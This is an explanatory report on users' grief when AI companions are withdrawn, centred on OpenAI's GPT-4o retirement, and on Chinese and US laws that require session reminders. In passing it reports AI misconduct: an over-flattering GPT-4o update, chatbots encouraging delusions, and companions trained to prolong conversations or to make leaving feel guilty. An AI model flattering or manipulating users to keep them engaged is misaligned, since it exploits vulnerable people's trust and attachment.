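GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Paying users could soon choose GPT-4o again.

The service they got back was not quite the same. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who used GPT-4o for comfort could be switched away from it when she wanted it most. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) lists this switching among the changes that kept the protest going.

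On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models had improved in personality and creative work, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models would let it focus on the ones most people use. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

The 0.1% could still mean up to 900,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, or fewer if OpenAI counted only those who used ChatGPT on a given day. The share would also be higher among people who could choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, and only paying users could select GPT-4o, 2% of them chose it each day.

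OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason in the announcement, though it could have. It had withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the update flattered people too much, and it had described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance." Users would have had to answer an argument about safety differently from one about how few of them were left.

### What GPT-4o's users said they had lost

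Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes, such as running a creative business built around it. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." The posts came from 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each, so a few prolific writers could have shifted these percentages considerably.

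Many users objected to losing the choice of model as much as to losing GPT-4o itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai found that posts describing a forced change were more likely to demand rights, and concluded that how a company makes a change can matter as much as the result. The argument about choice doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o was good for anyone, since adults are allowed to choose many things that are bad for them.

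Users also argued that the replacements were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared the psychological safety of successive GPT models, disputes this and treats the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a sound judgment of what the new models could do. But a new model could score just as well on empathy and still not be the one that someone had talked to for a year.

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 302 users of AI companions. Some imagined an update that made their companion better at understanding language, and others imagined one that let it talk to thousands more people and fall in love with hundreds of them. Both groups considered the update a technical improvement. Expected mourning averaged 21 points in the first group and 40 in the second, compared with 14 among people whose companion stayed the same.

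Boles reports that the share of negative posts in ChatGPT forums rose from 20% to 33% after GPT-5 arrived, a smaller increase than in the Replika forums. About 15% of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, compared with 20% for Replika. These mental health figures count mentions in posts, not diagnoses. De Freitas also told Boles that people who post on Reddit probably react more strongly than the average user.

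The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it themselves. He argued that OpenAI contradicts itself if it calls the model both too outdated to keep and too valuable to release. But if the model sometimes encourages delusions, OpenAI couldn't fix or recall the copies people had already made.

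Software developers could still use versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid programming interface. This was a poor substitute for most people, and Wu notes that OpenAI never preserved a dated copy of the later version that ChatGPT users had known. OpenAI is due to shut down the remaining versions on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

### Thirty disruptions compared

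*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a companion. Safety or legal pressure was a reason in 15, business problems in 11 and product development in 5, with one case counted twice. Companies gave at least a week's notice, which the researchers counted as adequate, in only 10 cases. In 8 cases, they offered practical help such as an export tool, a refund or continued access to the old version.

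For 19 of these cases, the team compared posts in the product's Reddit forums during the 90 days before the change and the 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for unrelated trends. Posts expressed more anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts immediately after the change, and their grief-related language became more emotionally intense. The reaction was generally worse when the change removed something people had used to sustain the relationship and, on several measures, when the company offered no practical help.

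The rise can't be generalized to all changes, because a change that left the companion accessible was included only if users had visibly objected. For the same reason, the study can't show how often updates cause distress. It also can't reliably estimate how much practical help matters, because it has only 19 cases and companies that offer help may also differ in other ways. Two weeks is too short to distinguish temporary distress from lasting harm.

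### Why the same distress supports opposite conclusions

Suppose Ruth cries for a week after an update changes her Replika. Her grief may mean that the attachment was harmful and Replika should never have fostered it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) takes roughly this view. It lists the lack of a natural end to the relationship and the risk that a company will discontinue the product as harmful traits, though it offers its account of how they cause harm as hypotheses to test. Her grief may instead mean that she had something valuable and the company should not have taken it away. De Freitas leans towards this view, telling Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them exposed to what the company does.

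Ruth's tears are consistent with both readings, because people suffer when they give up cigarettes and also when a friend moves abroad. Her crying shows that she was attached to Replika, but if she was equally likely to cry in either case, it should not change anyone's estimate of whether Replika was good for her.

The two conclusions are also compatible. A company may have been wrong to encourage an attachment in 2022 and wrong to end it without warning in 2023, just as a doctor who should not have prescribed a sedative should not stop it overnight.

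Researchers would need to see how people were doing months later to find out whether the companion had been good for them. If the attachment was harmful, people who lost their companion should eventually sleep better, see more of their friends and feel less lonely than similar people who kept theirs. If it was valuable, they should be worse off and have found nothing to replace it.

The comparison group is essential because people recover even from losing things that were good for them. Suppose that users' loneliness averages 60 out of 100 before a withdrawal, 80 a week later and 55 after six months. If similar people who kept their companion went from 60 to 45 over the same period, the loss left users 10 points lonelier than they would have been, even though they ended up less lonely than before. The average could also hide that the loss helped Ruth, who has a sister to visit, and harmed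 someone with no other company.

No study has yet followed people this way. The closest experiment is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a randomized trial in which some people stopped using AI for a time. They became less lonely than the control group, and were still less lonely in a follow-up survey of 442 people two weeks after the trial period ended. Their emotional state did not differ from the control group's. This somewhat supports the view that people can be better off without AI. However, the participants had agreed to stop and could start again afterwards, while Replika's users had not agreed to the change or been promised that it would be reversed.

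*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 users of Character.AI for about a year, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots by the end. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. That also fits the first reading, but the study didn't assign anyone to keep or stop using chatbots, and people whose lives are going badly may be more likely to keep a companion.

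OpenAI could easily have obtained much better evidence. It could have retired GPT-4o in February for a random half of the people still using it, kept it available until May for the rest, and surveyed both groups just before the May retirement. Nobody would have lost the model sooner than they actually did.

### What a careful withdrawal would include

A company withdrawing a companion carefully would give people notice, reduce their access gradually, let them keep their conversations, offer a comparable replacement and direct them to human help if they need it. The table shows how much of this each company did.

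| Element | Replika, 2023 | OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | It publicized GPT-5, but users complained of no warning that GPT-4o would go | 15 days |
| Gradual reduction | None | None | None after the announcement, though paying users had had six more months |
| Conversations | Account stayed open | Chats stayed in the account, with an export tool | Same as in August |
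| Replacement | Old version after seven weeks, for earlier users | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for paying users | Newer models with settings for warmth and tone |
| Human help | Hotline links from Reddit moderators, not the company | No referral that the studies mention | None in the announcement |

Advance notice has the best evidence behind it. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Replika could easily have given notice, because the Italian order concerned Italians' data and did not require an overnight change for adults elsewhere. Notice is harder to justify when a feature is dangerous, because a delay prolongs the danger. In that case, a company could restrict the feature immediately for the people most at risk and tell everyone else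 when their access will change.

There is less evidence for reducing access gradually. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) recommend phasing companions out and adding a "sunset mode" in which the companion talks about the coming change, but they have not tested either idea. A companion that discusses its own ending could help someone say goodbye, or it could plead in a way that makes them feel guilty for leaving, so a company would need to test its replies carefully first.

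Replika and OpenAI both chose to let people return to the old version, but the evidence on this remedy seems to conflict. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update, which in some cases made their companion cold. Expected mourning after the cold update averaged 51 points, but 39 if the company let people switch back. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts on the end of AI relationships and found that people who thought a change was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. One user kept loading old conversations into new chatbots, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again."

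These findings are compatible if the harm comes from hoping for a return that people can't bring about. People can stop searching for the old companion when a button restores it, but a rumor that it may come back keeps them searching. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o without a final date, it relieved people's distress but also taught them that protest works, which may be one reason the campaign lasted so long. Restoring the model with a fixed end date six months away would have given them the same time with less false hope.

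Exported conversations can contribute to the same cycle, but they also let people keep a record of something that mattered to them. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, many of the 58 users in a study by Jaime Banks tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. A company can't decide for users whether that is healthy, and deleting everything would take the decision away from them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves were more likely to move on. This must be partly because they were ready to leave, so a company can't expect the same result from inviting everyone to say goodbye. It can at least let people choose their own last day within the notice period and avoid mocking them. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5, and a member of its technical staff later posted that he hoped the model "dies soon," according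 to Wu.

Both companies neglected referral to human help more than any other element. A hotline number suits someone in immediate danger, but many of these users were grieving. Someone who has just lost a companion may need a person to talk to at the hour when they used to talk to it. A company that knows when it will withdraw a companion can arrange staffed support for that week and tell users about it in advance.

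## Laws that interrupt long sessions: China, New York and California

In July 2026, several large Chinese AI companies withdrew AI companions as new national rules took effect. The rules restrict how companies may keep people talking and how far they may encourage attachment. New York and California had already passed narrower laws, which require companies to show some users a notice every three hours.

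### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the rules in April 2026, effective July 15. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, published a full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if these don't involve such interaction.

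If Ruth and Tomás lived in China, the rules would cover her companion but probably not his questions about shipbuilding, even though he talks for twelve times as long. It is less clear whether they would cover an assistant that mostly answers factual questions but comforts some users at night. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticize the rules for loose definitions and for leaving unclear which companies they regulate.

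The table shows what a provider must do for adults and minors alike.

| What happens | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Each time continuous use passes another two hours | Remind the user, in the chat or a pop-up, to watch the time |
| The provider finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Show a prominent notice that an AI generated the content |
| The provider finds extreme emotions | Generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help |
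| The user is clearly at risk of self-harm or suicide, or faces a serious financial loss | Step in with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| The user asks to leave | Stop promptly, without prolonging the conversation |

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an English summary, lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards people who show signs of dependence. In the full text of the rules, it is a separate duty that applies to all users. The reminder does not cap how long adults can use the service. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and must give them a special mode with optional time limits.

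The rules also forbid providers to please users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or addicted, and damage their real relationships, but translations differ on whether these are separate offenses. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) puts an "or" between dependence and damaged relationships, while the two law firms' versions seem to require both for a violation. If so, regulators would have to show that a chatbot had harmed someone's relationships, which researchers have found very hard to do.

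Another article bans providers from making dependence, addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Regulators wouldn't need to prove harm to enforce this, but they would need evidence of the company's goal. A company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, as Chai did, could reply that its goal was users' enjoyment.

The duty to detect dependence is the most ambitious part of the rules, which don't define "excessive dependence." Suppose a service has a million users, 1% of whom are dependent, and its software detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 8,000 dependent users and 49,500 others, so only about one in seven flagged users would be dependent. That error rate may be tolerable for showing a pop-up but much less so for calling a relative, which is why the rules reserve outside contact for clear emergencies.

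In China, services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must file a safety assessment that covers, among other things, the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Regulators may therefore obtain figures on daily use that no company publishes, although the rules don't require a breakdown by hours or make the assessments public.

China's fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. For a large company, the greater threat is that regulators can order it to stop offering the service.

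### Companions disappear from Chinese apps

On the day the rules took effect, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen ended their companion features, according to Sixth Tone. Yuanbao, another large assistant, also suspended its customizable characters. In *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, Yang (2026) lists virtual romantic partners, recreations of dead people and chatbots based on particular characters among the removed features.

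Qwen's companions stopped immediately. Doubao gave users until October 15 to move theirs to Maoxiang, a companion app from the same company, before deleting them. But the two apps don't share servers, and users doubted that the characters would still be the ones they knew.

Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had spent more than five hours a day talking to a Doubao character based on Scaramouche, from the video game *Genshin Impact*. She told Sixth Tone that the character had pulled her out of self-doubt and that "the platform's decision effectively ended our relationship." She accepted that companies have to follow regulations but objected to the abruptness.

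Another user, Chen, had modeled a character on her former boyfriend using recordings of his voice. She and the character exchanged more than 35,000 messages in about eight months, roughly 140 a day. The article describes her use as an addiction that made her cling to the past. When the character disappeared, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid another platform to recreate him. Neither replacement felt the same, and she would pay to have the original back. If the rules were meant to free people like her, losing the character had not freed her, at least in the first weeks.

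The rules did not require companies to withdraw AI companions for adults, and they encourage companionship services for older people. ByteDance's decision to keep Maoxiang suggests that it wanted to separate companionship from an assistant with 382 million monthly users, perhaps to keep the whole assistant from falling under the rules. The cost of compliance may also have mattered. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in February, in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies.

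Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that she prefers better regulation of platforms to outright bans. She wants companies to give people ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters elsewhere. The rules cover part of this. They let users copy their chat histories and require a company to announce the end of a service in advance or, if it can't, promptly afterwards. But they don't say how far in advance, so a day's warning might be enough.

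In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, says China's rules will encourage companies to stop competing to maximize immersion and engagement. Liu Xiaochun, of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants systems to tell confused users that they are talking to a machine and encourage them to see friends and family. In the same article, Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University argues that software can identify risks in time for someone to step in.

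Supporters also point to a 2025 survey of 8,563 schoolchildren. *Heart meets bot* (Yan, 2026) reports that 61.7% used AI and that 21.5% would rather talk to it than to real people. Xinhua presents the 21.5% as a share of all the children, but Yan's wording suggests that it covers only those who used AI, which would make it about 13% of the whole group. That is still a lot of children, but their preference doesn't show that they spend hours chatting or have stopped seeing friends.

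### What New York and California require

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of China's rules with the laws in New York and California. She argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, leave adults to decide how to use it, and step in mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. This contrast fits California's first law well but New York's less well, because New York requires companies to interrupt adults who are in no danger.

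| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| What adults must hear | That they are not communicating with a human | That the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would be misled |
| How often | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | No interval stated |
| What minors must hear | The same as adults | That they are talking to AI, plus a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
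| Who can enforce it | The state attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | At least $1,000 in damages per violation, plus legal fees |

State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires a notice that only has to say the user is not talking to a human. The governor's office said the notice was meant to "interrupt extended use," according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. But a company could comply without mentioning time or suggesting that anyone stop.

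The law applies only to systems that remember earlier conversations to personalize later ones, ask unprompted emotional questions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt, even though some people use it as a companion.

California's broader definition covers any chatbot that gives humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs across several interactions. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) exempts a bot only if it is used solely for listed purposes such as customer service or productivity. That exemption would be hard to claim for an assistant that many people confide in.

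But California requires much less for adults. An adult who knows that Replika is software could talk to it for twelve hours without getting a notice. An earlier version of the bill would have required a notice for every user at least every three hours. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law contains neither provision, so it does not restrict designs that lengthen sessions.

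The three-hour reminder also applies only to users whom the company knows to be minors, so a 15-year-old who gives a false birth date may never see it. Companies must show it "by default," which may allow them to offer a setting that turns it off.

New York and California also enforce their laws differently. New York's attorney general can act before anyone is harmed, but users can't sue under the law themselves, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In California, a family can sue directly, but it must show that the violation caused an injury. It would be difficult to prove that a teenager was harmed because a pop-up failed to appear.

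### Other states, Congress and the European Union

By mid-2026, most other states with companion laws had adopted the same three-hour interval. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) names eleven states, including New York and California.

| Required reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
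| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Hawaii's legislature had also sent a bill to the governor, while Arizona's governor had vetoed one.

The laws differ more in what the notices must say than in when they must appear. Washington's hourly notice to minors doesn't have to suggest a break, but Oregon's, required every three hours, does, according to *The Rest of the West* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Oregon also protects users whom a company has reason to believe are minors, so a company can't rely on a false birth date if other signs point to a child. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. They also regulate engagement and design, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

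Some lawmakers have gone further than reminders for children. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026)). On September 10, California's governor signed SB 1119, which will impose time limits on minors and require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). The governor had vetoed a near-ban on chatbots for minors the year before, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

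Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed a package of online safety measures for children in late June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four competing bills on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have separately proposed a federal framework for chatbots that would address children's emotional dependence (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

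The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would add bans on manipulative design and let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists social media, shops, streaming and games among the services it would cover, but not companion chatbots. The act would probably still apply to them in some form, because it would replace the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position yet, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A switch that turns off an addictive feature helps only people who look for it, and Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much to users.

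### How to talk for four hours without a reminder

Suppose Mei, an adult in Shanghai, talks to a companion app for an hour each morning, lunchtime, evening and night. She spends 28 hours a week on it, but the Chinese rules never require the app to remind her about time, because they require a reminder only after two hours of continuous use. Her brother Jun uses the same app only on Sundays, for two and a half hours without a break, so he gets the reminder.

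The rules don't define "continuous," so companies must decide how long a pause ends a session. Mei wouldn't get a reminder under any reasonable cutoff, because her shortest break lasts three hours. With a very short cutoff, even more people would go without reminders. If five minutes of silence ended a session, someone could chat for an hour and fifty minutes, take a ten-minute break, and chat for another hour and fifty minutes without a reminder.

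The table compares Mei's day with a single four-hour session by counting the timed reminders and start-of-day notices due before the four hours are up. The last row shows an alternative that none of the three laws uses.

| Rule | Four one-hour sessions | One four-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | 1 |
| New York | 1 | 2 |
| California, adult who knows it is a chatbot | 0 | 0 |
| California, known minor | 0 | 1 |
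| Reminder after two hours in total that day | 1 | 1 |

In New York, Mei would get her one notice at 7 a.m., before she started chatting. Ruth would get the same notice before her fifteen minutes.

Mei's pattern may be more typical of companion users than a four-hour session, since nearly all the regular users in the MIT survey reported sessions shorter than an hour. A rule that interrupts sessions after two or three hours would rarely affect such people, however many sessions they had.

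Counting the day's total would fix this, and companies already have the necessary records. It would still miss someone who spent an hour and a half on each of three apps. It would also interrupt people with good reasons for long use, such as a novelist working on a draft. She could dismiss a message in a few seconds, but a time cap could make her lose an afternoon's work.

### Whether reminders and time limits work

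There seems to be no published trial of break reminders or time caps on chatbots. The nearest evidence comes from gambling, social media, phones and video games, where companies and governments have used similar measures for years.

Reminders that interrupt long sessions have done very little. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting*, studied a gambling site that showed people a message after 1,000 consecutive games. Only 0.67% of sessions ended after a simple message. When the message included that few people play so many games and that playing longer doesn't improve the odds, 1.39% ended, or about seven more sessions in every thousand.

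TikTok had a similar result with the 60-minute daily limit it introduced for teenagers in 2023, which they could extend by entering a passcode. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky that NPR reported on in 2024.

Limits that people choose for themselves have done better. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomized trial with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received a tool for setting their own daily limits on social media and other tempting apps. Over twelve weeks, this group used those apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the others. Many could override their limits, in some cases only after a delay.

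An interruption may also work better at the start of a session. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of an app that makes them wait briefly whenever they open certain other apps, then asks whether they still want to continue. They gave up on 36% of their attempts to open those apps, and by the sixth week they made 37% fewer attempts than in the first. The participants had chosen to install the tool and the study had no comparison group, so the effect on a typical user would probably be smaller. But Mei, who would never see a two-hour reminder, would see a pause like this four times a day.

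If the percentages carried over to chatbots, which is a large assumption, TikTok's limit would cut Mei's four hours a day by about three minutes, and a limit she set herself would cut them by about 38 minutes. Even with her own limit, she would talk for more than three hours a day.

Mandatory caps should have a stronger effect, but only if companies can enforce them. In November 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing at night. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than seven billion hours of playtime in China and found no credible fall in heavy gaming afterwards. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before the limits.

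The records didn't separate minors from adults, so heavy play may have fallen among minors without changing the total. For example, if minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the limits halved their number, heavy play overall would fall by 10%, but a 12.5% rise among adults would offset that. The study also covered only part of the industry and the 2019 rules, not the stricter ones that China introduced in 2021. Even so, it is a serious warning for California's new limits on minors, since children can borrow a parent's account or move to a product that doesn't enforce the rule. Ambrose (2026) similarly argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many chatbot bills copy methods that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans.

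A cap on a companion might be harder to evade than a cap on games, because users can switch to another puzzle game more easily than they can replace a character they are attached to, such as Scaramouche. That attachment could also make a cap hurt more. Character.AI's limits for minors have so far provided no direct evidence on either point.

The ban on obstructing people who want to leave may be the best-supported part of the Chinese rules. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that the ban will save people only about a minute of unwanted time per goodbye. Its main value is in sparing them pressure to stay.

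### Whether the reminder itself can hurt

Most of these notices tell people that the chatbot is not human, and some researchers doubt that this is good for them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know it isn't human, and that some confide in it because it isn't a person who might judge them. Reminding isolated people that their listener isn't real may make them feel more alone.

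Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gave the main reply before the state's law took effect. He told Gothamist, in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, that people know they are talking to AI but begin to react as if it were human, and that the reminder "interrupts that process." This is plausible, since people can know a fact without having it in mind, but Bores offered no evidence that a reminder every three hours weakens an attachment. Teenagers on Reddit described guilt and grief over characters they knew were software, which suggests that the knowledge alone doesn't prevent attachment. The reminder also wouldn't have helped Allan Brooks much, because he knew that ChatGPT was an AI and believed its claims anyway.

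Some evidence suggests that learning a message came from AI makes it less comforting. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that people felt less heard when they thought a supportive message came from AI instead of a human. However, companion users already know that an AI is replying. Reminding them might remove some of the comfort each time, or they might stop noticing the reminders after a week, as people do with cookie banners. The reminders would then have little effect, whether the harm critics fear or the benefit supporters expect.

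The objection applies least to China's two-hour reminder, which is only about time. A message such as "You've been chatting for two hours" doesn't tell a lonely person that her companion is unreal. New York's notice is entirely about the companion not being real. China's separate notice to people who seem dependent carries the most risk, because it goes to those with the strongest attachment and tells them that a machine wrote what they have been reading.

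A company could test this in California, where the law doesn't require either message for most adults. It could randomly assign adults who chat for more than two hours a day to see a reminder about time, a notice that the chatbot isn't human, or no message, then compare how long they talked and how lonely they felt over the next month. If the time reminder shortened use as much as the notice did and left people less distressed, New York would have good reason to change its wording.

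## Is it right to offer companionship to people who will use it for hours a day?

If an app shows a reminder after two hours, everyone who talks that long gets the same one. Suppose Walter, who is 74, has a lung disease that keeps him in his apartment. A nurse visits on Tuesdays and his daughter every other Sunday. He talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every afternoon, about baseball, his late wife and whatever is on television. Lena, a 19-year-old student, talks to a character on the same app from eleven at night until three in the morning. She sleeps for five hours, has stopped going out with her roommates and is failing a course. Both pay $10 a month, and both would tell the company that they want to continue.

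A company can let people talk to its chatbot for hours a day, design the app to make them talk longer, or tie its income to the time they spend. An argument that justifies one of these may not justify the others.

### Reasons to offer it

The simplest argument for offering companionship to heavy users is that adults may decide how to spend their time. Nobody needs permission to watch television for four hours. Even *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2021), which criticizes addictive products, cites philosophers who think paternalistic rules insult people by implying that they don't know what is good for them. A time cap would imply this about Walter, who understands his own situation better than any product team does.

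But Lena may have two wishes that conflict. If she resolves every evening to stop at midnight and carries on until three, it isn't clear which choice the company should respect. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that addiction damages autonomy in this way, by weakening people's ability to keep an activity from taking over their lives. Lena still has a good case against a lockout, because a company is badly placed to judge which wish is really hers. But her freedom to choose doesn't justify the company in making it harder for her to stop at midnight.

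Another argument is that some people have no better company available. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who has some sympathy for the critics, makes this argument in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025). He points out that rich people can pay for company, but that there isn't enough money or manpower to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener day after day. At an assumed $25 an hour, a paid companion for Walter's four hours a day would cost $36,500 a year, compared with $120 for the app.

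In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Bloom gives the example of an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, however often she repeated herself. He also wants people to compare chatbots with the alternatives. Just as we should ask whether self-driving cars kill people less often than human drivers do, he thinks we should ask whether people become depressed or delusional more often after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a therapist, their mother or a friend. For someone who is alone, the alternative may be television rather than another person.

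The problem with this argument is that a cheap substitute can make the shortage worse. A city that could pay for a weekly visitor may decide that Walter already has company, and his daughter may skip a Sunday for the same reason. This risk is a good reason to keep up the visits, but it doesn't justify taking away the app, which would make Walter suffer for other people's neglect.

The third argument is about the value of feeling heard. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how a machine's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, leaving aside whether a machine can have empathy. It argues that human welfare could improve if more people felt understood and cared for. It cites a study in which people who confided in a chatbot felt as good afterwards as people who confided in a person. In informal tests, Inzlicht and colleagues also found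 that ChatGPT kept expressing concern and didn't favor one group over another.

Bloom, one of the four co-authors, describes a comparison of nearly 200 answers to medical questions on Reddit. Health professionals who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's answers empathic about ten times as often as the doctors'. But the raters weren't the patients, and Inzlicht and colleagues accept that how recipients feel matters more.

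Even if they feel much better, that supports giving them access to a chatbot but not any particular number of hours. The first hour of feeling heard may help a lot and the fourth very little. For that fourth hour, Walter gives up a game show and Lena gives up an hour of sleep.

### Profiting from weak self-control

Bhargava and Velasquez wrote about social media before ChatGPT existed, but much of their case also applies to chatbots. They begin with harm, which they measure against the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities that a dignified life requires. The list includes bodily health, the ability to plan one's own life, and affiliation with other people, and Lena's nights damage all three. The evidence that heavy chatbot use harms people in general is much weaker, so whether this argument applies depends on the individual.

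They next argue that addictive platforms insult users as well as harming them. A cigarette doesn't change to suit each smoker, but a platform can use a person's own behavior to make it harder for that person to leave. They consider this worse than paternalism, which at least takes the person's interests into account. Training a companion on the replies that kept its users talking comes close to what they describe, especially if the company tailors the replies to each user.

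Finally, they accuse the platforms of exploitation, which they define as taking advantage of someone's vulnerability for one's own ends in a way that disrespects them, even without intending harm. Walter is vulnerable, and the company profits from his loneliness. But doctors profit from illness, and we don't usually call that exploitation unless they keep their patients ill. The company would be exploiting Walter if the chatbot acted hurt whenever his daughter had visited, but if it asked how the visit had gone and he enjoyed telling it, the company would just be selling him something he wants.

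Bhargava and Velasquez argue that the benefits of social media don't justify its addictive features, because it could deliver those benefits without them. People can keep in touch with distant relatives without an endless feed. This argument is weaker for companions. A company can drop farewells that make people feel guilty without taking away anything Walter values, but he is paying for patience, warmth and availability at any hour, which are also part of what keeps Lena awake. Since the company can't remove these qualities without removing the benefit, it has to weigh that benefit against the harm.

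### Whether a chatbot has anything of its own to give

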